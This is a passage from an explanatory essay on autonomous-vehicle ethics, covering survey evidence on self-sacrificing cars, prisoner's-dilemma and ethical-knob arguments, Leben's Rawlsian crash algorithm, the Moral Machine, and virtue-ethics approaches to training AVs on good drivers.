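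Game theorists can accept most of this criticism. They can add other people's welfare to the payoffs, as social value orientation does, but they still need a moral argument for how much weight to give it. They can use the theory to check whether a policy will work once people adapt to it. If a city gives cars priority between crossings, never enforces the rule and licenses only cars that always stop, pedestrians who want to save time will ignore the rule. A utilitarian who expects the rule to shorten journeys will be mistaken, and someone who defends it as fair will find that only the most considerate pedestrians obey it and wait while everyone else crosses.

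## Ethics settings that road users could agree to in advance

Game theory can be used to predict how people will behave once they know what a car will do, as in the crossing game, but it also has a use in moral argument. Philosophers in the social contract tradition hold that a rule is fair if everyone it binds would have accepted it beforehand, and games help to show which rules self-interested people have reason to accept. For AVs, the rule is the ethics setting, the part of the programming that determines how much weight each person's safety gets. Passengers, pedestrians and cyclists could agree in advance on how every car should treat them, since there is no time to negotiate just before a crash.

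### Approving of a car and wanting to ride in it

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, ran six online surveys of Americans. Most of the questions were about an AV that must either hit pedestrians or kill its own passenger. In the first survey, of 182 people, 76% thought it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. They also rated how AVs ought to behave, and their median answer was 85 on a scale where 0 meant always putting the passenger first and 100 meant keeping casualties as low as possible. In the second, of 451 people, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian, but approval rose with the number of lives saved.

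People answered differently when asked what they would buy. In the third survey, 259 people imagined riding in the car with someone else, such as a family member. They still rated sacrificing the passengers as more moral than not. But their median likelihood of buying a car that would do so was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that would protect them even if it killed 10 or 20 pedestrians. In the fourth survey, 267 people divided 100 points among several algorithms. They gave the algorithm that killed its passenger to save ten people a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but 33 for a car they would buy themselves.

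Most participants did not want the law to require the sacrifice either. Among 376 people in the fifth survey, average support for such a law stayed below the midpoint of the scale, even when the sacrifice saved ten lives. Among 393 people in the sixth, the median likelihood of buying an AV was 59 if it was unregulated and 21 if it had to minimise casualties. Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that requiring AVs to minimise casualties could increase deaths overall by delaying the switch to safer cars.

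They also warn that these attitudes formed at the very start of a public debate and might not last. Their participants were not a representative sample, and none of them could buy a driverless car. People are clearly less reluctant to ride in AVs now that driverless taxis are in regular use, but these rides do not show whether passengers would accept a car that might sacrifice them.

### A prisoner's dilemma

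Bonnefon and colleagues describe the pattern as a social dilemma, in which everyone does better if all cooperate but each person is tempted to leave the cooperating to others. The simplest version is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two owners each choose a setting, with these payoffs (the first owner's come first):

| | Second minimises harm | Second protects self |
|---|---|---|
| First minimises harm | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
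| First protects self | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the second owner's car minimises harm, the first owner gets 4 instead of 3 by choosing self-protection. If the second owner's car protects its owner, the first gets 2 instead of 1. Self-protection is better for each owner whatever the other chooses, so both choose it and get 2 when they could have had 3. A signal can help players choose among the several equilibria of the crossing game, but the prisoner's dilemma has only one. Talking doesn't help there, because each owner would gain by breaking a promise to minimise harm.

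These payoffs only rank the outcomes, but a simple model of risk produces the same ranking. Suppose every dilemma sets one passenger against ten pedestrians, and everybody rides and walks equally often. In a year, each person has one chance in ten million of being the passenger in such a case and ten chances in ten million of being one of the pedestrians. An owner's yearly risk of death, per ten million, is then:

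| | All other cars minimise harm | All other cars protect their passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's car minimises harm | 1 | 11 |
| Owner's car protects its passenger | 0 | 10 |

Owners always lower their own risk by one by choosing self-protection, but if everyone does so, everyone's risk is ten instead of one. If each dilemma involved one pedestrian instead of ten, everyone's risk would be one whichever setting they all used, so they would gain nothing from an agreement. This fits the low approval for sacrificing a passenger to save one person.

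### The case for a mandatory setting

Gogoll and Müller argue that the law should impose one ethics setting on every car. *The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) summarises their argument that letting owners choose their own settings leads to a result that nobody wants. They argue that a mandatory setting that minimises the risk of harm is in everyone's considered interest, even though cars will sometimes sacrifice their passengers to save more people. In the example given, the law would cut each person's risk from 10 to 1.

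The argument is persuasive for people who both ride and walk, but weaker for someone who drives everywhere, whose risk would rise from zero to one. In the model, a person gains from the law only if their ratio of walking to riding is more than a tenth of the average. Most people probably walk that much, but the rest have no self-interested reason to agree. Gogoll and Müller could answer that people should choose a rule without knowing how much they walk, but this makes the agreement hypothetical.

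If ten people are in the road and one is on the pavement, a harm-minimising car swerves into the one. People who are equally likely to be in any of the eleven positions should welcome that, but someone who is careful never to step in front of traffic is more likely to be the person on the pavement. Lawlor (2022) argues in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles* that AVs should not swerve if this puts other people at risk, even if it would be right to divert the trolley in the standard trolley case. One of Lawlor's reasons is the importance of safe spaces. People might reasonably accept a somewhat higher total risk in exchange for places where no car will ever steer at them.

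### The ethical knob

Contissa and colleagues would leave the choice to the passenger. Their "ethical knob" has an altruistic setting that sacrifices the passenger to save others, an egoistic one that sacrifices others to save the passenger, and an impartial one that minimises deaths. If the passenger is not in danger, the knob has no effect and the car minimises deaths.

The case for the knob is partly legal. A driver who kills pedestrians because the only alternative was to die can often plead necessity. A programmer who makes the same choice in advance is in no danger, and Contissa and colleagues doubt that any legal system would excuse a program that killed many people to save one. The knob leaves the choice to the passenger, whose own life is at stake.

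A continuous version of the knob gives the passenger's life a weight *x* and everyone else's a weight 1 − *x*. The car multiplies each weight by that person's probability of death and chooses the action with the lower result. Suppose *x* is 0.6, swerving has a 0.5 chance of killing the passenger, and staying on course has a 0.9 chance of killing a pedestrian. Swerving scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and staying on course scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the car swerves. If the pedestrian's chance of dying were 0.7, staying on course would score 0.28 and the car would stay on course, although a car that weighted both lives equally would still swerve.

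With a weight of 0.95 on its passenger's life, the car would kill a pedestrian for certain to spare the passenger a 10% risk of death. Contissa and colleagues doubt that this would be lawful. They leave each legal system to limit how selfish a setting may be, and suggest that insurers charge more for selfish settings.

The knob alone does not solve the prisoner's dilemma, because each owner still gains by turning it towards egoism. An insurance premium that depends on the setting might solve it. In the example above, the egoistic setting spares its owner a one in ten million chance of death each year, which is worth $1 if a life is worth $10 million. It also exposes each of ten pedestrians to that chance, so it adds $10 a year to expected damages if courts award the full value of each life. An owner who had to pay the $10 would choose egoism only if they valued their own life at more than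 $100 million. This would deter most people, but those rich enough to value their lives that highly could buy the right to endanger pedestrians.

*Autonomous Vehicles and Ethical Settings* proposes a compromise in which the law requires a default setting but users keep some control. *No ethics settings for autonomous vehicles* rejects both mandatory and personal settings because both involve programming a car to choose one human life over another. However, engineers who program a car to always brake in its lane have decided that the people ahead of it will bear the risk.

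### Games in which the past matters

A law or a premium changes the players' payoffs, whereas *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence* (Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues, 2017) suggests changing how a computer solves the game. The paper uses the trust game, in which one player has $100 and may give up any part of it. The experimenter triples that part and hands it to a second player, who may return any amount. If the first player gives up $50, the second receives $150. If the second then returns $75, the first ends up with $125. If both players cared only about money, the second would return nothing, so the first would give nothing. In experiments, people in both roles generally give money.

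Social value orientation can explain some of this generosity, because it adds the other player's payoff to one's own. But Conitzer and colleagues argue that what players did earlier matters too. Keeping all $150 is a betrayal if the other player took a risk, but not if the money came from a lucky draw. They call for moral solution concepts, ways of solving a game that take such considerations into account.

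With one of these concepts, the computer solves the game repeatedly. In the first solution, neither player gives anything, and the first player keeps $100. The computer then changes the second player's preferences so that they want the first player to end up with at least $100, unless this would leave the second player worse off than before. With these preferences, a second player who receives $150 returns at least $50, so the first player no longer loses by trusting them.

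Road users trust one another in a similar way. Suppose a driver in a narrow street pulls in between parked cars to let an oncoming AV through. The AV could stop right there to drop off its passenger, saving them a short walk but trapping the driver who gave way. An AV designed only to save its passenger time would stop, but under the moral solution concept it would drive on, because the driver should not end up worse off for having been considerate.

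So far, this concept works only for two players who can both see everything relevant, which is rarely true of traffic. Ordinary game trees also leave out the difference between doing and allowing harm. If a runaway train will kill one person unless someone diverts it towards another, the two branches are identical, although many people think diverting it is wrong. Conitzer and colleagues suggest labelling one action at each decision as the passive one. Choosing that label is easy for a train on a track but harder for a car that corrects its steering several times a second.

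### Dilemmas that two cars face together

An agreement about settings also has to cover cases in which the result depends on more than one car. *Ethical Dilemmas in Strategic Games* (Naumov and Yew, 2021) gives an example in which four pedestrians are stranded on a busy road and two approaching AVs cannot stop in time. Each car can pull left, go straight or pull right into a bus. The table lists who dies under each combination of choices.

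| | Car B left | Car B straight | Car B right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car A left | Pedestrians | People in both cars | People in car B and its bus |
| Car A straight | People in both cars | Pedestrians | People in car B and its bus |
| Car A right | People in car A and its bus | People in car A and its bus | People in both cars and both buses |

If car A pulls right, people in car A and on a bus will die. If it doesn't, the result depends on car B. Together, the two cars can choose among four outcomes: the death of the pedestrians, a head-on collision, a collision between car A and a bus, or a collision between car B and a bus. Naumov and Yew say a group faces a dilemma between several statements if every strategy open to the group guarantees that one of them comes true, and no smaller set of statements meets this condition.

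Ethics settings can limit what each car may sacrifice. In 2016 a Mercedes-Benz manager told the magazine *Car and Driver* that an AV should first save the people inside it, a policy the company later retracted. A car following this policy would never pull right, which is sure to kill its passengers. If both cars follow it separately, they can still run over the pedestrians or collide head-on, because neither car's choice alone makes a collision certain. If the policy applies to their joint decision, it rules out the head-on collision too, and the pedestrians are sure to die. A manufacturer therefore has to decide whether a policy covers each car or the whole fleet. A fleet-wide policy might sacrifice a passenger in one car to save two in another.

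Giving every car an impartial setting would not by itself solve the problem. Suppose each car carries one person and hitting a bus kills three people in all. The least bad outcome is then the head-on collision, which kills two, but it happens only if one car pulls left and the other goes straight. If each car chooses at random, half the time they make the same choice and kill all four pedestrians. Road users would have to agree on whose lives count and also on a convention or radio link to coordinate the cars.

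### Leben's Rawlsian algorithm

A driver who rarely walks has no selfish reason to accept a mandatory harm-minimising setting. The political philosopher John Rawls addressed such conflicts of interest by imagining people choosing their society's rules behind a veil of ignorance, which hides their own position in that society. He argued that they would use maximin, choosing the option whose worst-off person fares best. Derek Leben applies this idea to crashes in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017). The veil would hide whether a person was a passenger or a pedestrian, as *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) explains.

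The algorithm has four steps:

1. Estimate each person's chance of survival under each action.
2. Find the lowest chance under each action.
3. Choose the action whose lowest chance is highest.
4. If actions tie, set the tied chances aside and compare the next lowest. If nothing separates them, choose at random.

Suppose an AV can stay in its lane or swerve, with these chances of survival:

| | Passenger | Pedestrian | Sum | Lowest |
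|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| Swerve | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A car that maximises the expected number of survivors stays in its lane, while Leben's car swerves. Geisslinger and colleagues' planner also uses maximin, but applies it to the greatest possible harm regardless of probability, so a remote chance of death outweighs a certain broken leg. Leben's version takes probability into account by using each person's chance of survival.

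Leben's algorithm can let many people die to save one. *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2017) gives the example of a car that can hit either four pedestrians, leaving each with a 5% chance of survival, or a wall, leaving its passenger with a 1% chance. Anyone the car spares has a 99% chance. The algorithm chooses to hit the pedestrians because the lowest survival chance is then 5% rather than 1%. About 3.8 people die on average, compared with about one if the car hits the wall.

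The result also depends on differences in survival chances that are too small for any AV to estimate. If the passenger's chance were also exactly 5%, the lowest chances under the two options would tie. Leximin, a rule economists have long used, breaks such ties by setting aside one person with the lowest chance under each option and comparing the rest. It would spare the pedestrians, because hitting them would leave three more people with a 5% chance, while sparing them would leave everyone else with a 99% chance. If the passenger's chance fell to 4.9%, the car would hit all four pedestrians.

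### Would people behind the veil choose maximin?

Contissa and colleagues use the veil of ignorance to argue against the algorithm. In their example, staying on course gives one pedestrian a 90% chance of dying, while swerving gives each of three passers-by a 60% chance. Under maximin, the car should swerve. But a self-interested person who was equally likely to be any of the four would choose to stay on course, because their chance of dying would be 22.5% rather than 45%. They find maximin more plausible when the injuries are certain and differ in severity. If the choice is between one person losing the use of both legs and three people each losing the use of one leg, equality might be a reason to choose the second, though they call this very debatable.

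Keeling also rejects the algorithm. Rawls's theory concerns the distribution of primary goods, which people want whatever else they want. Survival is plausibly one of these, but a chance of survival may not be, so Leben's parties are really choosing between gambles. Keeling's argument relies on a standard principle about gambles, the Archimedean property. If a person prefers A to B and B to C, then for some small enough chance ε,

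(1 − ε)·A + ε·C is better than B

For example, A might be arriving by car, B staying at home and C dying on the way. Most people accept the gamble between A and C whenever they travel. Strict maximin over outcomes would require them to stay at home, since death is the worst that can happen on the road.

Leben's version does not forbid travel, but it still gives extreme priority to the worst-off person. Suppose one action gives each of nine people a 90% chance of survival and a tenth person 20%, while another gives each of the nine 30% and the tenth 21%. Maximin requires the second action. For someone with an equal chance of being any of the ten, that lowers the chance of survival from 83% to 29%.

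A Rawlsian could reject the Archimedean property for losses as serious as death, but this is hard to reconcile with crossing roads, which means accepting a small risk of death for a minor benefit. A Rawlsian could also reply that people behind a thick enough veil cannot assign probabilities to being one person or another, and so cannot calculate an average. Leben cannot easily give this reply, because the case for the tie-breaking step assumes that each person has an equal chance of being the next-worst-off player.

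According to Philosophical Disquisitions, Leben answers that any moral rule produces counterintuitive results if a machine follows it consistently. That is true, but it does not favour maximin over its rivals. Leben also considers the worry that people might take fewer precautions, since the algorithm protects whoever is most likely to die. Leben convincingly replies that seat belts and helmets are still worth wearing because such dilemmas are so rare.

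In *Ethics for Robots*, Leben gives a broader defence of maximin. He argues that moral theories are attempts to solve the problem of cooperation among self-interested organisms, and that maximin solves it best. In the prisoner's dilemma, maximin selects the cooperative outcome because its lowest payoff, 3, is higher than that of any other outcome. But adding up the payoffs selects the same outcome, since they total 6 if both players cooperate and at most 5 otherwise. The need for cooperation therefore gives no reason to prefer maximin to minimising total harm.

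### What millions of people chose

Surveys offer a more direct way to find out what people want. The largest is the Moral Machine, an online game that showed people pairs of crash outcomes and asked which the car should choose. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 40 million decisions, made in ten languages by players from 233 countries and territories. Vice reported that people generally preferred to save humans over animals, more people over fewer and the young over the old, with some differences between cultures. According to MIT News, most also preferred to save law-abiding bystanders over pedestrians who might be jaywalking.

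Although the sample was large, it does not represent national populations, because the players chose to visit the website. About a hundred of the 233 countries and territories supplied fewer than a hundred responses each. The game also made people choose between victims, but Bigman and Gray's survey showed that most people prefer equal treatment when that option is available. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (2024) considers such criticisms, rejects some, and defends the use of evidence about public preferences in regulation.

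Popular preferences can also conflict with the law or moral principle. Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance*, put 189 people in a virtual-reality car. They took potential victims' ages into account and were willing to drive on to a pavement to save more lives, both of which conflict with the German ethics code. Bergmann and colleagues recommend reflective equilibrium, Rawls's method of adjusting principles and intuitions to each other until they fit, and do not conclude that the code is wrong. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* holds that no amount of public support can justify preferences about sex, ethnicity or religion, because no reasonable moral theory supports them.

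People's preferences also depend on the role they imagine themselves in. In *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021) randomly assigned 325 people, most of them young, to judge crashes as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. Each crash pitted one passenger's life against the lives of one, two, five or ten pedestrians. Those in the passenger's role were always the least willing to sacrifice the passenger, and those in the pedestrian's role were the most willing. As the number of pedestrians grew, the groups moved closer together, and a majority in every role favoured saving many lives over one's own. A later experiment used indirect questions to check whether people were only trying to look good, and found no sign of it.

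This is better evidence of a possible agreement than a single average because it identifies a rule that people accept from each position. It supports sacrificing one passenger to save many people, but not to save one or two.

### From certain deaths to small risks

Most of these studies describe deaths that are certain, but Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, asked Germans about small risks in ordinary traffic. Each participant saw an AV driving between two other vehicles and could move it left or right in 99 steps. Moving closer to one vehicle made a collision with it more likely, and any collision would kill everyone in both vehicles. The total risk of a collision was lowest in the middle. Across 29 versions of the scene, Krügel and Uhl varied the number of people in the other cars, replaced one car with a cyclist, and put the participant inside the AV or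 left it empty.

On average, people moved the AV away from the car with more passengers, accepting a higher chance of a crash to make a crash with many deaths less likely. They did much the same when they imagined themselves in the AV, although moving it raised their own risk. Krügel and Uhl estimate from their statistical model that people who imagined themselves in the AV moved it about eight steps further from a car with five occupants than from a car with one. People gave cyclists slightly more room than a car with one occupant, even though everyone would die in either collision.

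Krügel and Uhl infer that the social dilemma may be less severe when people face risks instead of certain death. Someone may enter a burning building to save a child if they have a good chance of getting out, but not if they are sure to die. This is encouraging for a mandatory setting, because a harm-minimising car would mostly impose small risks.

The results describe only people who understood the task, because the analysis included only the 1,807 of 4,104 participants who answered both control questions correctly. Participants knew that the risk was very small but not how small, and it is easy to be generous in a questionnaire. In a follow-up, however, 50 of 57 people correctly identified where the AV's passenger was safest, so most of the generosity probably did not come from a misunderstanding. *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving* (Krügel and Uhl, 2025)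 reports very similar preferences among nearly 11,000 people in eight countries, so the pattern may not be specific to Germany.

### From preferences to agreement

A preference is what someone would choose for themselves or recommend to others. Agreeing to a rule also means accepting it when it goes against them, in return for others doing the same. Participants in Bonnefon and colleagues' research approved of harm-minimising cars but rejected a law requiring them, so a researcher who had asked only about approval would have wrongly predicted support for the law.

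The method of asking people also affects which settings they appear to support. The Rees Jeffreys Road Fund describes British research on self-driving cars in which workshop participants strongly suggested that the cars must always obey the rules of the road. But survey respondents who had to choose between breaking a rule and causing an injury wanted the car to break the rule. There was also broad support for the principle that AVs should not take risks to save time, although every journey above walking pace takes some risk to save time. Support for such a principle could count as consent only if people had seen what it implied.

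Researchers can test hypothetical agreement by asking people to choose without knowing which person they will be. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium* cites psychological research in which choices behind a veil of ignorance often closely matched utilitarian ones. This counts against Leben's assumption that self-interested people would choose maximin, but only where maximin and utilitarianism disagree. If the choice is between one certain death and several, leximin also saves the larger number. A better test would use unequal chances, such as Contissa and colleagues' 90% for one person and 60% for each of three.

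Even if people clearly favoured a rule behind the veil of ignorance, they would not be bound by it once they knew their real positions. A driver who never walks could admit to having agreed to the rule in a questionnaire and still vote against it. A mandatory setting would have to win support from people who know roughly how much they walk, cycle and ride, and the model above suggests that most of them would gain from it. Bonnefon and colleagues' participants considered a car that was certain to kill them, rather than a law that would cut their yearly risk of death from ten in ten million to one in ten million.

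## Driving as a person of good judgement would

A law can set how much weight every car gives to each person's safety, but a driver also has to notice who is at risk. A driver who sees a pedestrian glance at a bus across the road may slow down before the pedestrian runs to catch it, and no ethics setting would produce that response by itself. Virtue ethics is about people who reliably notice such things, care about them and act well as a result. Its supporters want AVs to drive as such a person would, using rules and weights as aids.

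### What Aristotle means by virtue

The main source is Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, from the fourth century BC. Aristotle holds that people are born without virtues but able to acquire them. They become brave or fair by repeatedly doing brave or fair things, until acting that way is a settled disposition. The disposition includes feelings as well as behaviour. A driver who curses while giving way to a cyclist has behaved correctly but isn't yet considerate, because a considerate driver doesn't mind waiting.

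Each virtue of character lies between two faults, as courage lies between cowardice and foolhardiness. This "mean" is the right response in the circumstances and need not be halfway between the extremes. For example, 50 km/h is halfway between standing still and 100 km/h, but it is too fast outside a school at closing time and too slow on an empty motorway.

Finding the mean in a particular case takes practical wisdom, or phronesis. Aristotle thinks this comes only with experience, because it concerns particular situations as well as general truths, and remarks that "a young man of practical wisdom cannot be found". Berberich and Diepold (2018), in *The Virtuous Machine*, infer that a machine must also learn from realistic data before it can act well. They follow the philosopher Shannon Vallor in dividing practical wisdom into three abilities: noticing what matters morally, extending concern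 to the right people, and judging what to do. Thought experiments specify what matters morally, but a driver has to notice it unprompted and decide in time to act, as when a ball rolls into the road.

Aristotle also distinguishes natural virtue from full virtue. Groff and Symons, in *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, compare natural virtue to the character of a nice teenager, who has good habits and wants to do the right thing. Natural virtue is enough in routine situations. Full virtue adds practical wisdom, which people need when their habits give no answer or their principles conflict. A considerate new driver may stop for everyone standing at the kerb, while an experienced one can often tell who wants to cross.

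### Between recklessness and timidity

Berberich and Diepold interpret courage in a machine as assessing risk appropriately. A foolhardy machine ignores dangers, while an easily frightened one fails to act because of all the bad outcomes it can calculate. A reckless AV passes a cyclist with only a metre of clearance, and a timid one follows the cyclist for ten minutes along a straight, empty road. Following for twenty seconds before a blind bend is not timid, because the bend is a good reason to wait. Waymo's cars were arguably too timid when they waited at unlit traffic signals during the San Francisco power cut.

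Berberich and Diepold also treat respect for the law as a mean, between lawlessness and blind obedience. Their example is an AV still waiting at a red light after three hours. The light has presumably failed, and a sensible driver would look carefully and cross. Somebody would have to answer for the decision to break the law, but Berberich and Diepold leave open who.

An AV that has waited three hours at a red light should clearly go, but the mean does not determine whether it should go after three minutes or after ten. An engineer could choose a limit and put it in a rulebook, like the limit on waiting behind a parked van. But a good driver would probably look for signs that the light had failed, such as the other directions turning green several times in a row, rather than count minutes. A rulebook could include those signs too, once somebody had thought of them.

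Few would dispute that cars should be neither reckless nor timid, and a utilitarian's cost function also produces behaviour between these extremes. Virtue ethics differs in how it finds the right point. Aristotle thought people learn it from experience and from others who already judge well, and could not derive it from a formula.

### Learning from good drivers

Berberich and Diepold therefore want machines to imitate moral exemplars, people whose conduct is worth copying. They recommend inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward that engineers have specified, as in Roff's account. Inverse reinforcement learning instead estimates the reward that would best explain someone's observed behaviour, and the system then trains on that estimate. This is useful because good drivers can rarely state their priorities as numbers, and an engineer who tried to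 do it for them would leave things out.

Suppose a model driver comes up behind the cyclist from the earlier example, where a wide pass causes three injuries per ten million encounters and waiting causes none. If the driver waits when the delay is twenty seconds, those twenty seconds matter less to them than three ten-millionths of an injury. If the same driver passes when waiting would take two minutes, the two minutes matter more. To this driver, one second of delay is therefore as bad as 0.025 to 0.15 ten-millionths of an injury, and further observations would narrow the range.

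However, the driver may have waited for a reason the recording missed, such as a wobble that made the pass look riskier than usual. The system would then overestimate how patient the driver usually is. It also still uses a cost function, although the weights come from a person's conduct instead of an engineer's estimate. Berberich and Diepold think machine learning suits virtue ethics better than utilitarianism, because learning is central only to virtue ethics. But a utilitarian machine can also learn from the results of its actions. Their proposal is distinctive because the machine learns from good people.

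Finding enough good examples is difficult. Berberich and Diepold consider the lives of saints and Plutarch's biographies, but conclude that there are too few of these and that their situations differ too much from modern ones. They suggest recording how large numbers of people respond to a standard set of situations. These people would probably behave better than usual, though not like saints, because they would know they were being recorded. Berberich and Diepold recommend realistic simulation for rare, dangerous situations. If a machine learns in the real world, they want limits on what it may try.

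Gibea and Uszkai report that Kulicki and colleagues point out that most AVs already learn from data when to brake, accelerate or change lanes, and regard this training as a form of Aristotelian habituation. Both processes involve repetition, but repetition can also produce faults. Aristotle observes that people become bad builders by building badly, and likewise, whether training makes a car considerate depends on the driving it is trained on.

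### Virtues in engineering, and the problem of crashes

Some writers apply virtue to the people who design and use the car. Gerdes, who devised the three ranked laws with Thornton, later argued that care, civility, courage and flexibility have a place in the development of AVs. An engineer who values care might, for instance, test whether the car recognises people in wheelchairs even if no regulation requires it. Nyholm similarly argues that cars should be designed to help their users act carefully and responsibly. This matters most in cars that sometimes hand control back to a human.

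According to Gibea and Uszkai, Gerdes concedes that virtue ethics offers less explicit guidance in traffic than rival approaches do. The difference is greatest in a crash, and Gurney found it hard to give a virtue-based account of what an AV should do when a collision is imminent. When the bus swerves towards the AV on the bridge, one brave and considerate driver might brake and another might steer into the side, and neither choice would show a defect of character.

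In *Aristotelian Virtue Ethics as an Impasse-Resolver for the Discussion Surrounding Autonomous Vehicles*, Wapniarski proposes concentrating on how well the system performs rather than on whom it should hit, and improving it continually so that accidents become less likely and a moral dilemma "does not occur". Abstract arguments about whom to hit have not reached a conclusion, and appeals to law or economics leave open how to write the law and how to measure the gains. Surveys don't settle the matter because people's answers depend on who is in the car.

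That claim is too strong. Improvement makes dilemmas rarer, but when an AV cannot stop in time, its software still determines what it does. Utilitarians and rule-makers also want continual improvement, so the need for it is not a reason to prefer virtue ethics to their views.

Berberich and Diepold have a better reason for setting trolley cases aside. They argue that a situation's details make it moral, that the trolley problem leaves these details out, and that much of the skill lies in recognising a situation before it becomes urgent. A good driver might have slowed down when the bus first began to drift. This is a strength of the approach, but it doesn't help a driver who had no warning. A virtue ethicist can accept that several manoeuvres would then be defensible and let the manufacturer choose a simple default, such as braking, but that default would come from a rule rather than from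 the idea of a virtuous driver.

### A junction in Bucharest

Gibea and Uszkai focus more on everyday coordination. They define driving phronesis as the ability to make driving decisions that fit the context and draw on experience, especially where road users have to coordinate. In their terms, a good driver is skilful and well-meaning but tends to stick to the formal rules even when they do not fit the situation. A wise driver also knows how the rules work in a particular place and can anticipate what others will do. In Bucharest, people have to react quickly when a light turns green or they want to merge. A wise driver from Bucharest who visits Thessaloniki for the first time will notice the mopeds and scooters and drive less aggressively.

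One case is a real junction in Bucharest. The road has three lanes. Lanes 1 and 2 are for traffic going straight on, most of which uses lane 1 to reach an overpass. Lane 3 is for turning right. Just before the junction, a fourth lane opens, also for turning right, which drivers can enter from lane 2 or lane 3.

At rush hour, most people want to turn right. Conscientious drivers queue in lane 3, while others drive up lane 2 and move into lane 4 where it opens. No rule gives either group priority at that point, and drivers from lane 3 sometimes block those coming from lane 2.

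Drivers in lane 2 look like queue-jumpers to someone in lane 3, and Gibea and Uszkai agree that some of them are. But lane 2 gives right-turning cars more room to queue, which can help traffic overall even though it obstructs a lane meant for going straight on. After several years, the authorities made this apparent queue-jumping the official route by installing a barrier that keeps cars from lane 3 out of lane 4 and lets cars from lane 2 enter it freely. Gibea and Uszkai warn that the barrier may work badly if more traffic heads for the overpass, because lane 1 might no longer be enough for it.

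Gibea and Uszkai argue that a driver with practical wisdom recognises a genuine dilemma here. This driver does not assume that everyone in lane 2 is selfish, takes no unnecessary risks, and still tries to arrive on time. This is good advice about blocking other people, but it does not settle which lane to queue in. Gibea and Uszkai also give no traffic measurements. Before the barrier, drivers who had all queued in lane 3 could still have spread across both turning lanes once lane 4 opened, so using lane 2 may have only shortened the queue, without getting more cars through the junction.

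An AV's designers would have to settle the question. Gibea and Uszkai expect that a car trained with traffic rules as filters would stay in lane 3 even when lane 2 was the better choice. If the car learned from recorded driving, somebody would first have to label the recordings, and could label the drivers in lane 2 either as free-riders or as examples to follow. Gibea and Uszkai want the labels to reflect driving phronesis, so the labellers need to have it.

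### Whose habits to copy

Gibea and Uszkai propose making AVs "digital duplicates" of idealised local drivers, with different versions for cities such as Bucharest, Cairo and New York. As with other imitation learning, the cars may copy common bad habits. They describe the model as an idealised version of the median driver, but the actual median driver may well speed. If half the drivers on a street with a 50 km/h limit exceed 58, a car that copies the median will do 58. Aristotle's mean is the speed that suits the street, however fast most people drive.

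They reply that engineers should consult pedestrians and cyclists, that the proposal covers only some coordination problems, and that they want to duplicate only virtuous driving, which rules out copying average driving. But engineers then have to recognise virtuous driving before they can copy it, and they cannot learn from local custom which customs are good.

In the other Bucharest case, drivers going straight on cut across a painted traffic island, which frees a lane for others. Gibea and Uszkai regard this as a wise informal convention because it puts nobody in danger. Drivers elsewhere might say the same about edging through a crossing while people are still on it, but the pedestrians would disagree. Consulting pedestrians is therefore the most important part of the reply, because they bear much of the risk and a car that learns only from drivers won't learn how pedestrians judge its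 manoeuvres.

### Turning virtues into software

Several researchers have tried to put virtue into a form that computers can use. Howard and Muntean, whose design Bauer's utilitarian machine was meant to rival, combine learning from moral examples with evolutionary computation, which varies a population of candidate programs and keeps the most successful. Stenseke also uses neural networks, and turns eudaimonia, Aristotle's term for a flourishing life, into a reward that the machine tries to maximise, as Zurek and Stachura-Zurek (2024) explain in *Virtue ethics in autonomous agents*. This machine must learn both which actions lead to good results and what counts as good. Zurek and Stachura-Zurek accept learning about actions, but think people should specify what is good, so that machines follow human ethics instead of developing their own.

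In their own model, a virtue is a set of minimum levels for certain values. An option *x* satisfies a virtue if

vₙ(x) ≥ vₙᵐⁱⁿ

for every value *n* that belongs to the virtue. Here vₙ(x) is the degree to which the option promotes the value, and vₙᵐⁱⁿ is the minimum that the virtue requires. The machine discards every option that fails any virtue and chooses the one it prefers from the rest.

They do not apply the model to driving, but the cyclist example can illustrate it. Suppose care requires a safety score of at least 0.8 and confidence requires a progress score of at least 0.3.

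| Option | Safety | Progress | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass at one metre | 0.60 | 0.90 | Fails care |
| Pass at a metre and a half | 0.85 | 0.80 | Satisfies both |
| Stay behind | 0.95 | 0.20 | Fails confidence |

The two minimums exclude the reckless option and the timid one, much as Aristotle's mean does. But if an oncoming lorry lowers the safety score of the wide pass to 0.3, every option fails a minimum, although staying behind is plainly right. Zurek and Stachura-Zurek leave such cases to a separate policy, and suggest that engineers could add a rule for choosing the lesser evil. Alternatively, the minimum for progress could fall when there is oncoming traffic. Somebody would then have to specify every circumstance that should change a minimum, and recognising those circumstances requires practical wisdom.

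The model has much in common with rulebooks. Its minimums resemble the acceptable levels of risk in Wongpiromsarn's version, while a rival model by Bench-Capon represents a virtue as an order of priority among values. Zurek and Stachura-Zurek prefer minimums because they stop a machine from sacrificing too much of one value for a large gain in another. They do not leave the ethical part to a neural network, because explicit minimums make decisions easier to predict and explain. They think measuring how far each option promotes each value is harder, and are not sure anyone can build a system to do it.

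Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, start from the idea that a virtue persists when incentives, companions or circumstances change. One technique in their research plan trains a system to maximise

J = E[R] − λL

where E[R] is the expected reward for doing the task. *L* measures how far the system's behaviour departs from a "virtue prior", a template that gives the probability of each action in good conduct. The number λ determines how much this departure counts.

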